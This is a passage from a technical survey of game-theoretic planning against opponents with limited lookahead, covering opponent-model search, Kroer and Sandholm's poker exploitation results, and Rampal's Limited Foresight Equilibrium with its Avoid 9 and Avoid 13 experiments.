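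Carmel and Markovitch dealt with the problem differently, in a version called M*-epsilon, where the planner allows for an error of up to ε in each of the opponent's scores. In Donkers's tree, the opponent scores P at 6 and Q at 7. If ε is less than ½, he must still prefer P, and the planner goes right. If ε is more than ½, he might prefer Q, so she prepares for the worse reply and goes left. With a very large ε, she plays as she would with minimax.

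Errors can also come from her own evaluation function, and these are easier to overlook. Under minimax, she assumes he will avoid any position she scores highly, so overrating one often has no effect on the result. With an opponent model, she looks for high-scoring positions that he will let her reach, and some of those scores are high only because she has misjudged the position. Donkers points out that possible gain and risk are calculated from her evaluations, so they are reliable only if she knows the true value of every position.

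Experiments in checkers showed that using a wrong opponent model can do harm, and Donkers found the same in some of his experiments. *online papers* also mentions a loss from overestimating the opponent's strength, so assuming a longer horizon than the opponent has is not a safe default either. Donkers began his research with high hopes for the method but concluded that "its applicability is clearly less than expected previously".

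### When players cannot see everything

In poker, a player does not know which position he is in, because he can't see his opponent's cards. The positions he can't tell apart form an information set, and he must choose the same action at all of them.

The exploiter cannot work back through such a game one branch at a time, because the best way to play one hand depends on how she plays the others. If she bet only her good hands, her opponent would learn to fold whenever she bet. M* does not apply, so Kroer and Sandholm developed a separate theory for this case. Their exploiter is fully rational, and her opponent has a horizon k and an evaluation function h.

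At an information set I, the opponent chooses from the actions a that maximise

max over σ of Σ P(s | I) · Σ P(s′ | s, a, σ) · h(s′)

The outer sum covers every position s in the information set, and P(s | I) is the probability that he is at s, given how she plays and how the cards fall. The inner sum covers the positions s′ he could reach k moves after I if he takes action a. The plan σ sets his own later moves inside the horizon. He chooses it freely and may later abandon it. Chance moves, such as dealing a card, count towards k.

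He therefore predicts her moves correctly but can be wrong about his own, as in Rubinstein's version with free planning. He judges play only by the values at the edge of his horizon, or by the true payoff if the game ends before then.

### Why she commits in advance

The formula requires him to know how she plays. In a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other), he would have to work this out by reasoning about the whole game. Kroer and Sandholm think this contradicts the idea of a limited horizon, so they concentrate on commitment strategies, where she fixes her strategy first and he responds to it.

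He still needs to know what she will do inside his horizon, but he can learn that by watching her. This fits some real situations, such as ticket inspection, where transport inspectors set their patrol schedules before passengers decide whether to buy a ticket. Similarly, a biologist may try to steer an evolving population, which adapts to her actions without looking ahead.

Kuhn poker, a standard test game, shows how she can profit. The deck is a king, a queen and a jack. Each player puts in 1 and receives one card. She moves first and can check or bet 1. If she bets, he calls or folds. If she checks, he can check or bet 1, and if he bets, she calls or folds. If neither folds, the higher card wins. With perfect play on both sides, she loses an average of 1/18 per hand. In one equilibrium, she checks every hand. If he then bets, she always calls with a king, calls with a queen one time in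 three, and folds a jack.

Suppose that he has k = 1, and that h gives the exact value of every position in this equilibrium. She has checked and he holds the jack. If he checks, he loses 1. If he bluffs by betting, his evaluation depends on her card:

- If she holds the queen, he expects to win 1 two-thirds of the time and lose 2 otherwise, which averages 0.
- If she holds the king, she will call, so he expects to lose 2.

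In equilibrium the two cards are equally likely at this point. A bluff is then worth −1 to him, the same as a check.

She now commits to betting every king and a third of her jacks, and checking everything else. If he bets after a check, she calls with every queen. When he holds the jack and she checks, he correctly infers that she has the queen. A bluff now looks worth 0 to him, so he always bluffs, she always calls, and he loses 2. Over all possible deals, she wins an average of 1/18 per hand instead of losing 1/18.

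His evaluation function misleads him because it describes a player who usually folds the queen. With k = 2, he would predict her call, so he would check.

### Which versions of the problem are hard

Kroer and Sandholm asked how difficult it is to compute her best commitment. A polynomial-time method runs in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the game tree. An NP-hard problem has no such method unless P = NP, which most experts doubt. How he breaks ties matters here too. When he rates several actions equally, he may follow a fixed rule, choose the one that is best for her, or choose the worst for her.

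| His information | His horizon | How he breaks ties | Finding her best commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| He always knows his position | 1 | by a fixed rule, or against her | polynomial time |
| He always knows his position | 1 | in her favour | NP-hard |
| He always knows his position | 2 or more | any way | NP-hard |
| Some positions look alike to him | 1 or more | any way | NP-hard |

In the easy case, his best actions depend only on h, so she can list them before she chooses her strategy. If he looks further ahead or is unsure of his position, his choice depends on what she does, so she has to work out his choice and her strategy together.

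A friendly opponent can be harder to plan for than a hostile one. If he breaks ties against her, they play a zero-sum game over the tied actions, which can be solved efficiently. If he breaks ties in her favour, they have to coordinate. Kroer and Sandholm show that this can be as hard as setting a list of variables to true or false so as to satisfy as many conditions as possible. In the corresponding game, she chooses the settings, and for each condition he picks the variable that she has set most helpfully. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee her more than 7/8 of the best possible result.

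Finding a Nash equilibrium is easy when the opponent has k = 1 and always knows his position. Otherwise it is PPAD-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known.

### The program and the poker experiments

For the hard cases, Kroer and Sandholm wrote mixed-integer programs. These are optimisation problems with linear constraints in which some of the variables must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1. Ordinary variables give the probability that the exploiter plays each sequence of actions. In the version where the opponent breaks ties in her favour, a variable yₐ equals 1 if he takes action a and 0 if he does not. For every pair of actions a and a′ at the same information set, the program requires that

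value of a ≥ value of a′ − M(1 − yₐ)

Both values come from his evaluation function at his own horizon, and M is a very large number. If yₐ = 1, the last term disappears, so he must value a at least as highly as every alternative. If yₐ = 0, the right-hand side is very negative and the constraint has no effect. The exploiter's strategy affects both values, so the program searches for the strategy that leads him to choose the actions that benefit her.

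When he breaks ties against her, she faces a zero-sum game against the tie-breaking rule for each list of actions that he might rate as best. Linear programming can solve each of these games, and the program uses variables restricted to 0 and 1 to search through the possible lists.

Kroer and Sandholm ran the version with hostile ties on two games. One was Kuhn poker, which has a game tree of 55 nodes, or positions. The other, which they call KJ, has 199 nodes and uses two kings and two jacks. In KJ, each player puts in 1 and gets a private card. There is a round of betting with bets of 2, then a shared card, then a second round with bets of 4. A player whose card matches the shared one wins, and otherwise the players split the pot.

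The opponent's lookahead was k = 1 or k = 2. His evaluation function gave the value of each position in an equilibrium, plus varying amounts of random noise. In one version, the noise was independent at every position, including final ones. In the other, which Kroer and Sandholm consider more realistic, he knew the final payoffs exactly and his errors built up with distance from the end. Each result is an average over at least 1,000 runs.

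In Kuhn poker, an exploiter who moved first could profit from an opponent with k = 1 even without noise, as in the example above. An opponent with k = 2 and no noise held her to the value of the game, as expected, because no hand lasts more than two moves after her first action, so he sees to the end of the hand. As the noise increased, she won more against both opponents.

The results for KJ are less settled. In their 2015 conference paper, Kroer and Sandholm found that with independent noise the opponent did worse with k = 2 than with k = 1, and called this the first known case of pathology in a game with hidden information. They found no pathology with the more realistic noise. They dropped the pathology finding from the 2020 version, where k = 1 does worse than k = 2 at low noise.

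The method does not yet scale to games of practical size. The program failed to solve Leduc hold'em, a simplified poker game with 1,935 nodes, within two hours.

### Exact values that still mislead

An opponent with exact equilibrium values can lose far more than he does in Kuhn poker. Kroer and Sandholm's 2015 paper gives an example with no hidden cards. In a simplified form, the exploiter can take 1 from her opponent at once or pass. If she passes, he can end the game with no payment or pass back to her. If he passes back, she can pay him 100 or take 100 from him.

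In one Nash equilibrium of this game, she takes the 1, he would end the game if she passed, and she would pay him 100 if he passed back. That payment looks absurd, but play never reaches it, so it doesn't lower her payoff and neither player can gain by changing strategy. If the opponent takes his values from this equilibrium, he believes that passing back is worth 100 to him.

The exploiter therefore passes. With k = 1, the opponent passes back because he expects 100 for doing so and 0 for ending the game. She then takes 100 from him. The stake could be any amount, so there is no limit to how much he can lose. With k = 2, he would see what she had committed to do and would end the game, but Kroer and Sandholm extend the trap to any finite horizon by adding more moves before the payment. If he tries to leave the path at one of these added moves, he loses twice as much.

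This trap would not work if he took his values from a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which she must choose sensibly at the last move too. Doing so would not help him in Kuhn poker, because equilibrium play reaches the position he misjudges. His values there are correct if she plays the equilibrium, but she no longer does.

### When the exploiter has the wrong model

Kroer and Sandholm warn that the exploiter needs to know her opponent's evaluation function, and that if she has it wrong, he may exploit her instead. A mistake about his horizon can have the same effect. The table shows her average result per hand in Kuhn poker with the equilibrium described earlier and with the strategy designed for k = 1.

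| Her strategy | He has k = 1 and equilibrium values | He has k = 2 and sees the whole hand |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | −1/18 | −1/18 |
| Designed for k = 1 | +1/18 | −1/9 |

Against k = 2 her losses double, because he no longer bluffs with the jack but still wins money from her when she calls with the queen against his king. Switching gains her 1/9 per hand if he has k = 1 and loses her 1/18 if he has k = 2, so she should switch only if she thinks the probability of k = 1 is more than one in three.

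Kroer and Sandholm think the danger is smaller in the applications they have in mind. Fare dodgers are unlikely to study the inspectors' beliefs and design a strategy against them, and many separate opponents would have to coordinate to do it. That seems reasonable for fare dodgers, but it gives a poker player little reassurance. With Gabriele Farina, they later extended the method to exploiters who are unsure of the evaluation function.

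The strongest poker programs mostly avoid the problem by aiming for equilibrium play instead of modelling a weak opponent. Pluribus, the first program to beat top professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em with more than two players, also searches to a limited depth. But where its search stops, it lets each player choose among several ways of continuing the game, instead of giving each position a single value. This guards against the kind of error the opponent makes in Kuhn poker, where he loses money by relying on a value that assumes she will continue in one particular way.

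Libratus, an earlier two-player program, exploited mistakes cautiously. It could sometimes calculate the minimum that an opponent's errors had already given away in a hand. It could then safely give back up to that amount, which let it consider strategies that would otherwise have been too risky.

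## Playing when the opponent's horizon is uncertain

As the Kuhn poker example showed, an exploiter who misjudges her opponent's horizon can do worse than she would with equilibrium play, so she needs some idea of how likely each horizon is. Paolo Turrini and Jeevant Rampal have each built a model in which players hold beliefs about how far ahead others see. Turrini's players are certain of their beliefs, which may be wrong, while Rampal's assign probabilities to the possible horizons and revise them as they watch the game.

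### What Ann thinks Bob thinks

The players in *Computing rational decisions in extensive games with limited foresight* see a limited part of the game tree from each position, as in sight-compatible backward induction. A player values a position at the edge of what she sees by averaging the payoffs from a sample of random continuations to the end of the game. She also has beliefs about what the other players see, which continuations they sample, what they believe about each other, and so on.

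In Turrini's example, Ann can end the game at g or hand the move to Bob. Bob can end it at f or hand the move to Charles, who chooses between d and e. Ann sees the whole tree. She likes d best, then g, with e and f tied for last. She believes Bob likes e best, then f, then d.

Ann also thinks that Charles will notice only d, but that Bob expects Charles to notice only e. She reasons as follows:

1. Charles will choose d, because he notices nothing else. She doesn't need to know his preferences.
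2. Bob expects Charles to choose e, which Bob prefers to f, so Bob will hand the move to Charles.
3. The game will therefore end at d, her favourite outcome, so she hands the move to Bob.

Under sight-compatible backward induction, Ann would have stopped at g because she prefers it to both f and e. If Charles preferred d, Bob would foresee this and stop at f, and if Charles preferred e, the game would end at e.

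Ann's plan depends on Bob being wrong about Charles. If Bob realises that Charles will choose d, he stops at f, and she does worse than if she had taken g.

The main restriction on these beliefs is that a player cannot believe anyone else sees a position that she does not see herself. The same restriction applies to beliefs about other players' beliefs. If Ann thinks Bob expects Charles to see a position, she must also think Bob sees it.

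With fixed horizons, a planner with k = 5 can now believe that the next player sees fewer than four moves ahead, but she still can't allow for his seeing more. A beginner facing a grandmaster may play more cautiously because she knows that he sees things she doesn't, but this model can't represent that belief.

### Why the chains of belief can be solved

Each link in a chain of beliefs concerns a later position than the one before it, and a player sees only finitely many positions, so every chain ends. The last player in a chain has only moves that lead straight to the edge of the visible tree, and the planner expects him to pick the best one he notices. She can then work backward, link by link, to her own move.

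Turrini proves that a solution always exists by repeating this procedure at every turn, using what the mover actually sees and believes. If every player assumes that the others share their view and valuations, the result is sight-compatible backward induction.

The number of chains is the main obstacle to computing the solution. A chain is a selection of later positions along one line of play, so a line of d moves can have about 2ᵈ chains. But if every position offers at least two moves and all lines are equally long, the tree has at least 2ᵈ positions. Turrini concludes that for a tree with n positions, the running time grows no faster than (n log n)², which is polynomial.

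This argument doesn't work for long, thin trees, such as the tree of the centipede game described below. If one of two moves always ends the game, each extra stage adds only two positions but doubles the number of possible chains. The method is still efficient there relative to the size of a full list of everyone's beliefs, but that list may be enormous.

Turrini does not specify where the beliefs come from. The model does not require a player to revise them when an opponent makes an unexpected move.

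### Limited Foresight Equilibrium

Rampal (2022), in *Limited Foresight Equilibrium*, treats each player's horizon as private information. The concept, LFE for short, applies to finite games in which players see all earlier moves. Rampal (2016), in a draft of *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices*, gives a working version of the definition, which amounts to the following steps:

1. Each player has one of several horizons. She knows her own, and everyone knows how common each horizon is.
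2. On her turn, a player cuts the game off at her horizon. At the edge, she gives each player a frontier value halfway between the lowest and highest payoffs that the player could still receive.
3. For each later move in her window, she considers every horizon that the mover might have. If he would see less far into the game than she does now, she predicts his move correctly.
4. If he would see at least as far as she does, she assumes that he plays rationally in the shortened game that she sees.
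5. She chooses her best reply, using beliefs about the opponent's horizon that follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence.
6. On her next turn, she repeats these steps with a window that reaches further into the game.

Step 4 resembles Turrini's restriction. A short-sighted player may know that far-sighted opponents exist, but she can't use what they see beyond her own horizon.

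The steps also imply that a player understands past moves better than future ones. Before her opponent moves, a player with horizon k can pick out only opponents with horizons of k − 2 or less, because any other opponent will see at least as far as she does. Opponent-model search requires the same two-move gap. By her next turn, her window has moved forward two stages, and she can work out what an opponent with any horizon up to k would have done. A player with k = 2 therefore cannot tell her opponents apart in advance, but she can learn something about them from their moves. A player with k = 1 never considers a reply, so her beliefs about her opponent do not affect her choice.

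### Acting short-sighted in the centipede game

In the centipede game, two players take turns to take the larger share of a growing pot or pass. Suppose there are four stages, with these payoffs:

| Stage | Who moves | Her payoff if the mover takes | His payoff if the mover takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | she does | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | he does | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | she does | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | he does | 8 | 32 |

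If the second player passes at stage 4, he gets 16 and the first player gets 64. By backward induction, he would take at stage 4, so she would take at stage 3, so he would take at stage 2, so she takes at stage 1 and gets 4.

Players with k = 1 behave very differently, passing until stage 4. At stage 1, she compares 4 for taking with a frontier value of (2 + 64)/2 = 33 for passing, so she passes. At stage 2, he compares 8 with (4 + 32)/2 = 18 and passes. At stage 3, she compares 16 with 36 and passes again. At stage 4, he sees the true payoffs and takes.

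Suppose that 20 per cent of players have k = 1 and the rest see the whole game. LFE then makes the following predictions:

- At stage 3, a far-sighted player takes, because her opponent will take at stage 4 whatever his horizon.
- At stage 2, a far-sighted player passes. He has a 20 per cent chance of facing a player who will pass again, so passing is worth 0.2 × 32 + 0.8 × 4 = 9.6, compared with 8 for taking.
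- At stage 1, a far-sighted player also passes, because she knows that he will pass whatever his horizon, and that she can then take 16.

She benefits because her first move looks like a short-sighted player's. If he knew she was far-sighted, he would take at stage 2 unless he had k = 1 himself, and passing would be worth only 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.8 to her.

If only 5 per cent of players have k = 1, she can't rely on this. If far-sighted players always passed at stage 1, he would learn nothing from a pass and would take. If they never passed, he would conclude from a pass that she was short-sighted and would pass too, so she would want to imitate a short-sighted player after all. In equilibrium, far-sighted players pass at stage 1 about 32 per cent of the time. A pass then raises his estimate of the probability that she has k = 1 from one in 20 to one in seven, which leaves him indifferent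 between taking and passing. A far-sighted opponent passes about 10 per cent of the time, which makes her indifferent as well. She gets 4 on average whether she takes or passes, so she gains nothing by imitation.

Rampal (2016), in *Behavioral Economic Theory and Experimental Investigation*, describes such incentives as reputation effects. They arise in LFE because players learn about each other's horizons during a single game. Because of these effects, an observer who sees someone pass early can't conclude that the player is short-sighted.

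### Giving up a sure win

People who pass in a centipede experiment may also be hoping that their opponent will be generous. Rampal (2020) avoided this problem in a later version of *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices* by using a game that only one player can win.

In Avoid 9, two players take turns removing 1, 2 or 3 items from a box of nine, and whoever removes the last item loses. The second player can always win by removing 4 minus the number the first player just removed, which leaves the first player with 5 items and then 1.

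Before the game, each player asks to move first or second, and the computer carries out one of the two requests at random. A player gets 500 points for winning after moving first, 200 for winning after moving second and 50 for losing. Someone who knows the winning method can therefore ask to move second for a safe 200, or gamble on moving first. Moving first earns more on average if the opponent makes a mistake more than one time in three.

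Of the experiment's 154 subjects, 74 trained by playing 12 rounds of Avoid 9 against each other, while the other 80 played an unrelated bargaining game. The share of trainees who asked to move first fell from 78 per cent in the first round to under 3 per cent in the last. The two groups then played eight rounds together, with a new opponent each time, and Rampal told all the subjects whether their opponent had trained.

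The table gives the percentage of experienced players who asked to move first in each of the eight mixed rounds, from Rampal's 2016 draft.

| Mixed round | Against an inexperienced opponent | Against an experienced opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 8 |
| 2 | 24 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 31 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 17 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 | 3 |

The difference is statistically significant in each of the first four rounds. Inexperienced players did not significantly change their choice depending on whom they faced. Generosity can't explain why experienced players gambled, because in the mixed rounds they won all 15 times that they moved first and an opponent's mistake then gave them a winning position.

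Moving first was a reasonable gamble in the first two mixed rounds. Experienced players who moved first against inexperienced opponents averaged 216 points, which corresponds to winning about 37 per cent of the time, just above the one in three they needed. They averaged 194 when they moved second, though the difference was not significant. But the inexperienced players learned quickly. In the next two rounds, experienced players who moved first averaged only 107 points, or about a 13 per cent win rate. In the first of those rounds, 31 per cent of experienced players still asked to move first, so they seem to have been slow to notice how much their opponents had improved.

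Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, found a similar adjustment in bargaining. Untrained subjects offered $2.11 on average, more than the equilibrium prediction. When subjects who had learned backward induction bargained with untrained ones, offers ended up halfway between $2.11 and the equilibrium prediction.

### Mistakes far from the end

The mistakes in Avoid 9 followed the pattern expected of players with short horizons. Over the whole experiment, players chose wrongly on 8 to 12 per cent of turns with six to eight items left, but on fewer than 2 per cent with two to four left. With four or fewer items left, a player with k = 1 can see how to leave exactly one.

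Players also tended to remove just one item when they were in a losing position. With nine items left, 41 per cent of moves removed one item, about 29 per cent removed two and 30 per cent removed three. LFE can explain this preference if some opponents have k = 2. Such an opponent avoids leaving two, three or four items, because he sees that he would then lose at once, but he chooses at random between his other moves. He makes a mistake two-thirds of the time with eight items left, half the time with seven and never with six, so a far-sighted player should leave him eight. The same reasoning favours leaving 2 instead of 3 in the race to 10.

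However, players showed an even stronger preference for removing one item when five were left, doing so in 54 per cent of their moves from that position. LFE can't explain this, since even an opponent with k = 1 plays perfectly from there. The players may simply have learned to prolong the game without working out which opponents would make mistakes.

### Judging an opponent by his play

In Rampal's second experiment, experienced players had to judge opponents by how they played. It had 102 new subjects, 48 of whom trained for eight rounds before playing six rounds with the others. In the first part of each round, each subject played a 13-item version of the game against a computer that never made mistakes. The subject decided who moved first and got 500 points for a win and 50 for a loss. In the second part, the subjects played each other at Avoid 13, which had the same rules and prizes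 as Avoid 9. Before the second part, experienced players saw how their opponent had played against the computer in that round, but did not learn whether the opponent had trained.

The percentages of experienced players who asked to move first against a human opponent, again from the 2016 draft, were as follows.

| Mixed round | Opponent had lost to the computer | Opponent had beaten the computer |
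|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 39 |
| 2 | 62 | 26 |
| 3 | 37 | 21 |
| 4 | 41 | 20 |
| 5 | 36 | 11 |
| 6 | 28 | 12 |

The effect is significant over the six rounds together, but when Rampal tests each round separately, it is significant only in the second and fifth. Players who had done well against the computer in training seem to have responded most, though the evidence for this is weaker.

The experienced players often misjudged their opponents. When Rampal asked them to guess whether their opponent had trained, they were right 45 per cent of the time after seeing only whether he had chosen to move first or second against the computer, and 62 per cent after seeing his whole game. They earned about the same from moving first as from moving second against opponents who had lost, averaging 193 and 188 points.

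The design gave players no incentive to pretend to be weak. When two perfect players both ask to move second, each gets that position half the time and averages 125 points. A player who tricked the other into asking to move first would be certain of 200, a gain of 75, but would give up 450 by losing to the computer on purpose. The lack of incentive makes the losses easier to interpret, but the experiment therefore does not test whether people would imitate a short-sighted player if it earned them more points.

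### Comparing LFE with other models

Rampal compared how well LFE and its rivals fit the data from the mixed rounds, using only the first three in Avoid 9. In the LFE version, players have one of three horizons:

- A player with k = 1 asks to move first or second at random, then moves at random until four or fewer items are left.
- A player who sees all but the last stage of the game asks to move first, because the frontier value is (500 + 50)/2 = 275 for moving first and (200 + 50)/2 = 125 for moving second. Once the order is settled, she sees to the end and plays perfectly.
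- A player who sees the whole game asks to move first only if she thinks her opponent is sufficiently likely to have k = 1. The threshold is 50 per cent in Avoid 9 and 37.5 per cent in Avoid 13, where he has more chances to go wrong.

*A Dynamic Level-k Model in Sequential Games* (Ho and Su, 2013) presents the main rival model. In Avoid 9, a level-1 player expects a random opponent, so she asks to move first and then plays perfectly. Players at level 2 and above also play perfectly but ask to move second. Level-0 players exist only in other players' beliefs. Rampal also tested a more flexible version with real level-0 players who move at random, and the form of quantal response equilibrium that McKelvey and Palfrey designed for sequential games.

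The table shows the log-likelihood of the data under each model. Values closer to zero mean a better fit.

| Model | Avoid 9 | Avoid 13 |
|---|---|---|
| LFE | −924.3 | −944.2 |
| Dynamic level-k | −947.1 | −1,111.9 |
| Level-k with real level-0 players | −941.2 | −969.9 |
| Quantal response | −949.1 | −1,488.8 |

LFE fits best in both experiments, but most of its lead over dynamic level-k in Avoid 13 has little to do with horizons. In Ho and Su's dynamic level-k model, players never make mistakes once the order of play is settled, and they never lose to the computer. In 57 per cent of the Avoid 13 observations, somebody made such a mistake or lost to the computer. The model can account for these observations only through an error term that gives every possible outcome the same small probability. Allowing the model to include actual level-0 players reduces LFE's lead from 168 points to 26,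 and the remaining difference is only marginally significant (p = 0.079). That smaller lead is better evidence for limited horizons, because level-0 players make as many mistakes near the end of the game as at the start, while the subjects made fewer near the end.

The quantal response model was at a disadvantage in Avoid 13 because it used one error rate for everybody and did not let players learn from their opponent's game against the computer. In Avoid 9, where the model allowed different error rates for experienced and inexperienced players, LFE's lead over it was only weakly significant (one-tailed p = 0.082).

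Level-k can also include mistakes that become less likely the more they reduce the player's payoff. In Rampal's 2016 draft, a model of this kind fitted the Avoid 9 data almost as well as an LFE version with four horizons, and it scored better on one of the two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. LFE had a clearer advantage in Avoid 13. The 2020 version omits this comparison on the grounds that the two models treat errors differently. That is a reasonable point about method, but it means the published results table lacks LFE's closest competitor in Avoid 9.

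The two experiments also test players' beliefs differently. For Avoid 9, Rampal estimated the share of each type separately for games between experienced and inexperienced players. The share of experienced players who behaved like the middle type rose from 5 per cent against experienced opponents to 31 per cent against inexperienced ones. Rampal interprets the increase as far-sighted players gambling on purpose, but the model did not predict its size.

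In Avoid 13, beliefs must follow Bayes' rule. Rampal estimates that 12 per cent of players have k = 1, 38 per cent are of the middle type and 50 per cent see the whole game. Players with k = 1 beat the computer one time in 18, the middle type beats it half the time, and those who see the whole game always beat it. An opponent's loss to the computer therefore raises the probability that he has k = 1 from 12 per cent to about 37 per cent, while a win lowers it to 1 per cent. Rampal's model predicts that every far-sighted player will ask to move first after a loss and second after a win. The prediction about losses is fragile, because 37 per cent is almost exactly at the threshold of 37.5 per cent. With slightly fewer k = 1 players, the model would predict no response to a loss.

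Success in other games does not settle the matter either. Rampal shows that LFE can account for experimental results in the centipede game and sequential bargaining, but Ho and Su's model also fits findings from both. Lin (2024) has since introduced another alternative, the dynamic cognitive hierarchy solution, which Rampal's comparison does not include.

None of these comparisons shows whether trained players look further ahead or have only learned to leave 9, 5 and 1, which takes no more than k = 1. Rampal cites earlier work in which experts at very similar games reasoned back from the end, which supports the first explanation. An experiment could separate the two explanations by letting trained players remove up to four items at a time. The numbers to leave would then be 11, 6 and 1, so players who had only memorised the old ones would start making mistakes again.

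## Inferring the horizon from observed actions

Rampal estimated how common each horizon was in a group of players. Someone who wants to exploit or help a particular player needs to know that player's horizon, and often must infer it from her moves alone. A move is evidence about her horizon only if planners with different horizons would be likely to play differently in the same position.

### From moves to probabilities

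The observer begins by listing the horizons he thinks possible and giving each a prior probability, his degree of belief before he sees her play. He then takes four steps:

1. For each horizon k and each position s where he saw her move, he works out Qₖ(s, a), the value that a planner with that horizon would give to each available move a.
2. He turns these values into choice probabilities with an error model, because real players don't always make the move they value most.
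3. For each k, he multiplies together the probabilities of the moves she actually made. The product is the likelihood of k.
4. He multiplies each likelihood by its prior and divides by the total, as Bayes' rule requires.

If she made moves a₁, a₂ and so on at positions s₁, s₂ and so on, the result is proportional to

P(k) × P(a₁ | s₁, k) × P(a₂ | s₂, k) × …

Suppose the observer is playing the race to 10 against a planner who uses naive lookahead with equal frontier values. He thinks her horizon is 1, 3 or 5, with equal probability. In his error model, she makes the better move 95 per cent of the time when she can identify it, and chooses at random when she sees no difference. She faces 2 and adds 1, which is a mistake. He adds 2. She then faces 5 and adds 2, which is correct.

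| | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong move at 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Right move at 5 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Likelihood | 0.25 | 0.475 | 0.0475 |
| Posterior probability | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.06 |

The likelihoods sum to 0.7725, and dividing each by this total gives the last row. The mistake at 2 is strong evidence against k = 5, because a planner with that horizon would have seen the win. The correct move at 5 is weaker evidence against k = 1, because a random choice would be correct half the time.

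An observer generally learns more from a mistake than from a correct move. A mistake at 2 favours k = 3 over k = 5 by 10 to 1, but a correct move there favours k = 5 by only 1.9 to 1. The observer would need to see five correct moves at 2 for the evidence to favour k = 5 by more than 20 to 1.

The answer also depends on the assumed error rate. If she makes the wrong move 20 per cent of the time when she can see the right one, the probability that k = 5 after the same two moves is 20 per cent instead of 6 per cent. An observer who doesn't know the error rate can estimate it together with k.

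Many studies use a softmax error model, in which the probability of a move is

P(a | s, k) = exp(βQₖ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQₖ(s, b))

The sum covers every available move b. A higher β means she picks the better move more reliably, and mistakes become rarer as the difference in value grows.

### Looking for informative positions

The observer might learn nothing from a third move in the same game. If he leaves 8, planners with any of the three horizons can see the winning move and make it 95 per cent of the time, so the posterior stays the same whatever she does. It also stays the same at 0, where none of the three can see the right move and all of them toss a coin.

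| Total she faces | Horizons that the move can separate |
|---|---|
| 0 | none of the three |
| 2 or 3 | 5 from 1 and 3 |
| 5 or 6 | 1 from 3 and 5 |
| 8 | none of the three |

If the list of candidates had included k = 2 and k = 4, he could not have used the two moves in the example to tell k = 1 from k = 2, or k = 3 from k = 4. To do that, he would need to see her play at 6 and at 3.

Position 8 is still useful for measuring her error rate, and with softmax it can also give evidence about her horizon. Let a win count as 1, an undecided position as 0 and a loss as −1. At 8, a planner with k = 1 compares a win with an undecided position, while one with k = 3 compares a win with a loss. If β makes the first planner err 5 per cent of the time, the second errs only 0.3 per cent of the time. A mistake at 8 would then favour k = 1 over k = 3 by 18 to 1, but a correct move would barely distinguish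 them.

An observer who is also her opponent can choose which positions she faces, but doing so may lower his payoff. If he faces 3, he can leave 4 and be sure of winning, or leave 5 to test whether she has a horizon of at least 3. The test makes sense only if they will play again and he can use what he learns. *How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1998) gives a general method for weighing what a player may learn from an action against the payoff it may sacrifice. The player keeps a probability distribution over models of the opponent and judges each action by its long-run contribution to expected payoff, which includes the benefit of anything learned from it.

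In a repeated game, the observer can use his own strategy to test the planner's horizon. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a planner who knows that her opponent copies her moves d rounds late cooperates if her horizon k is at least d + 1 and defects otherwise. The observer can start with a short delay and lengthen it each match. If she cooperates at d = 3 and defects at d = 4, her horizon is 4.

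Donkers proposes a simpler way to learn from records of past games. The observer lists several opponent types, each with its own rule for choosing moves, and keeps only the "unambiguous" positions, where exactly one type would have made the recorded move. The observer then estimates how often the opponent plays like each type from the share of these positions that match it.

This can throw away evidence about horizons. Suppose planners with k = 1, 3 and 5 all add 1 in the race when they see no difference between the moves. Only k = 1 adds 1 at 5, and only k = 5 adds 2 at 2. The planner with k = 3 always agrees with at least one of the others, so the method never identifies her, even though her moves at 2 and 5 together would. The estimates also lean towards types whose moves are more often distinctive.

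An exploiter who knows where her opponent tends to go wrong may not need to know his horizon. *Learning and Exploiting Relative Weaknesses of Opponent Agents* (Markovitch and Reger, 2005) takes this more direct approach.

### What can be mistaken for a short horizon

The calculation compares only the explanations the observer includes. If he considers only horizons, he will infer a horizon for any player, even one who plans over the whole game but has unusual preferences. To rule out other explanations, he has to change the game and see how the player responds.

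| Rival explanation | What he changes | If her horizon is short | If the rival is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| She discounts later payoffs | the size of a distant reward or penalty | she does not respond | she responds once it is large enough |
| She doesn't want the reward | how many moves away it is | she pursues it once it is within k moves | she ignores it at any distance |
| She has wrong beliefs about her opponent | the opponent, who is now a program whose rule she knows | the mistakes continue | the mistakes stop |
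| She slips at random | how far ahead she must look to find the right move | she errs mainly where k is too small | she errs equally often everywhere |

In the delayed version of tit-for-tat, varying only the delay is not enough to distinguish a short horizon from discounting. A player who sees the whole of an endless game but has a discount factor of 0.9 cooperates at a delay of three rounds and defects at a delay of four, as does the planner with k = 4. Now suppose that either player also loses 10 points in every round in which her opponent defects. At a delay of four rounds, the player who discounts now cooperates, because the added loss is large enough to matter even after discounting. The planner with k = 4 still defects, because the loss falls beyond her horizon.

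Wrong beliefs about a player's horizon are harder to rule out if she gains by appearing short-sighted, as in the centipede game. An observer using a simple planning model would mistake her deception for a short horizon, so he needs to work out what each type of player would do in equilibrium, as Rampal did.

Frontier values cause a more basic problem, because a good enough estimate can replace any amount of search. Suppose one planner uses naive lookahead with horizon k, and let W(s) be the value she would find by searching k − 1 moves ahead from position s. A second planner looks only one move ahead but uses W as her frontier value. Both give every move the same value, so under any error model based on those values they make each error with the same probability, and an observer cannot distinguish them from their play in that game.

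In the race, for example, the planner with k = 5 has a double with k = 1. The double believes that 4 and 7 are good totals to leave, that 5, 6, 8 and 9 are bad, and that the lower totals are all equally good.

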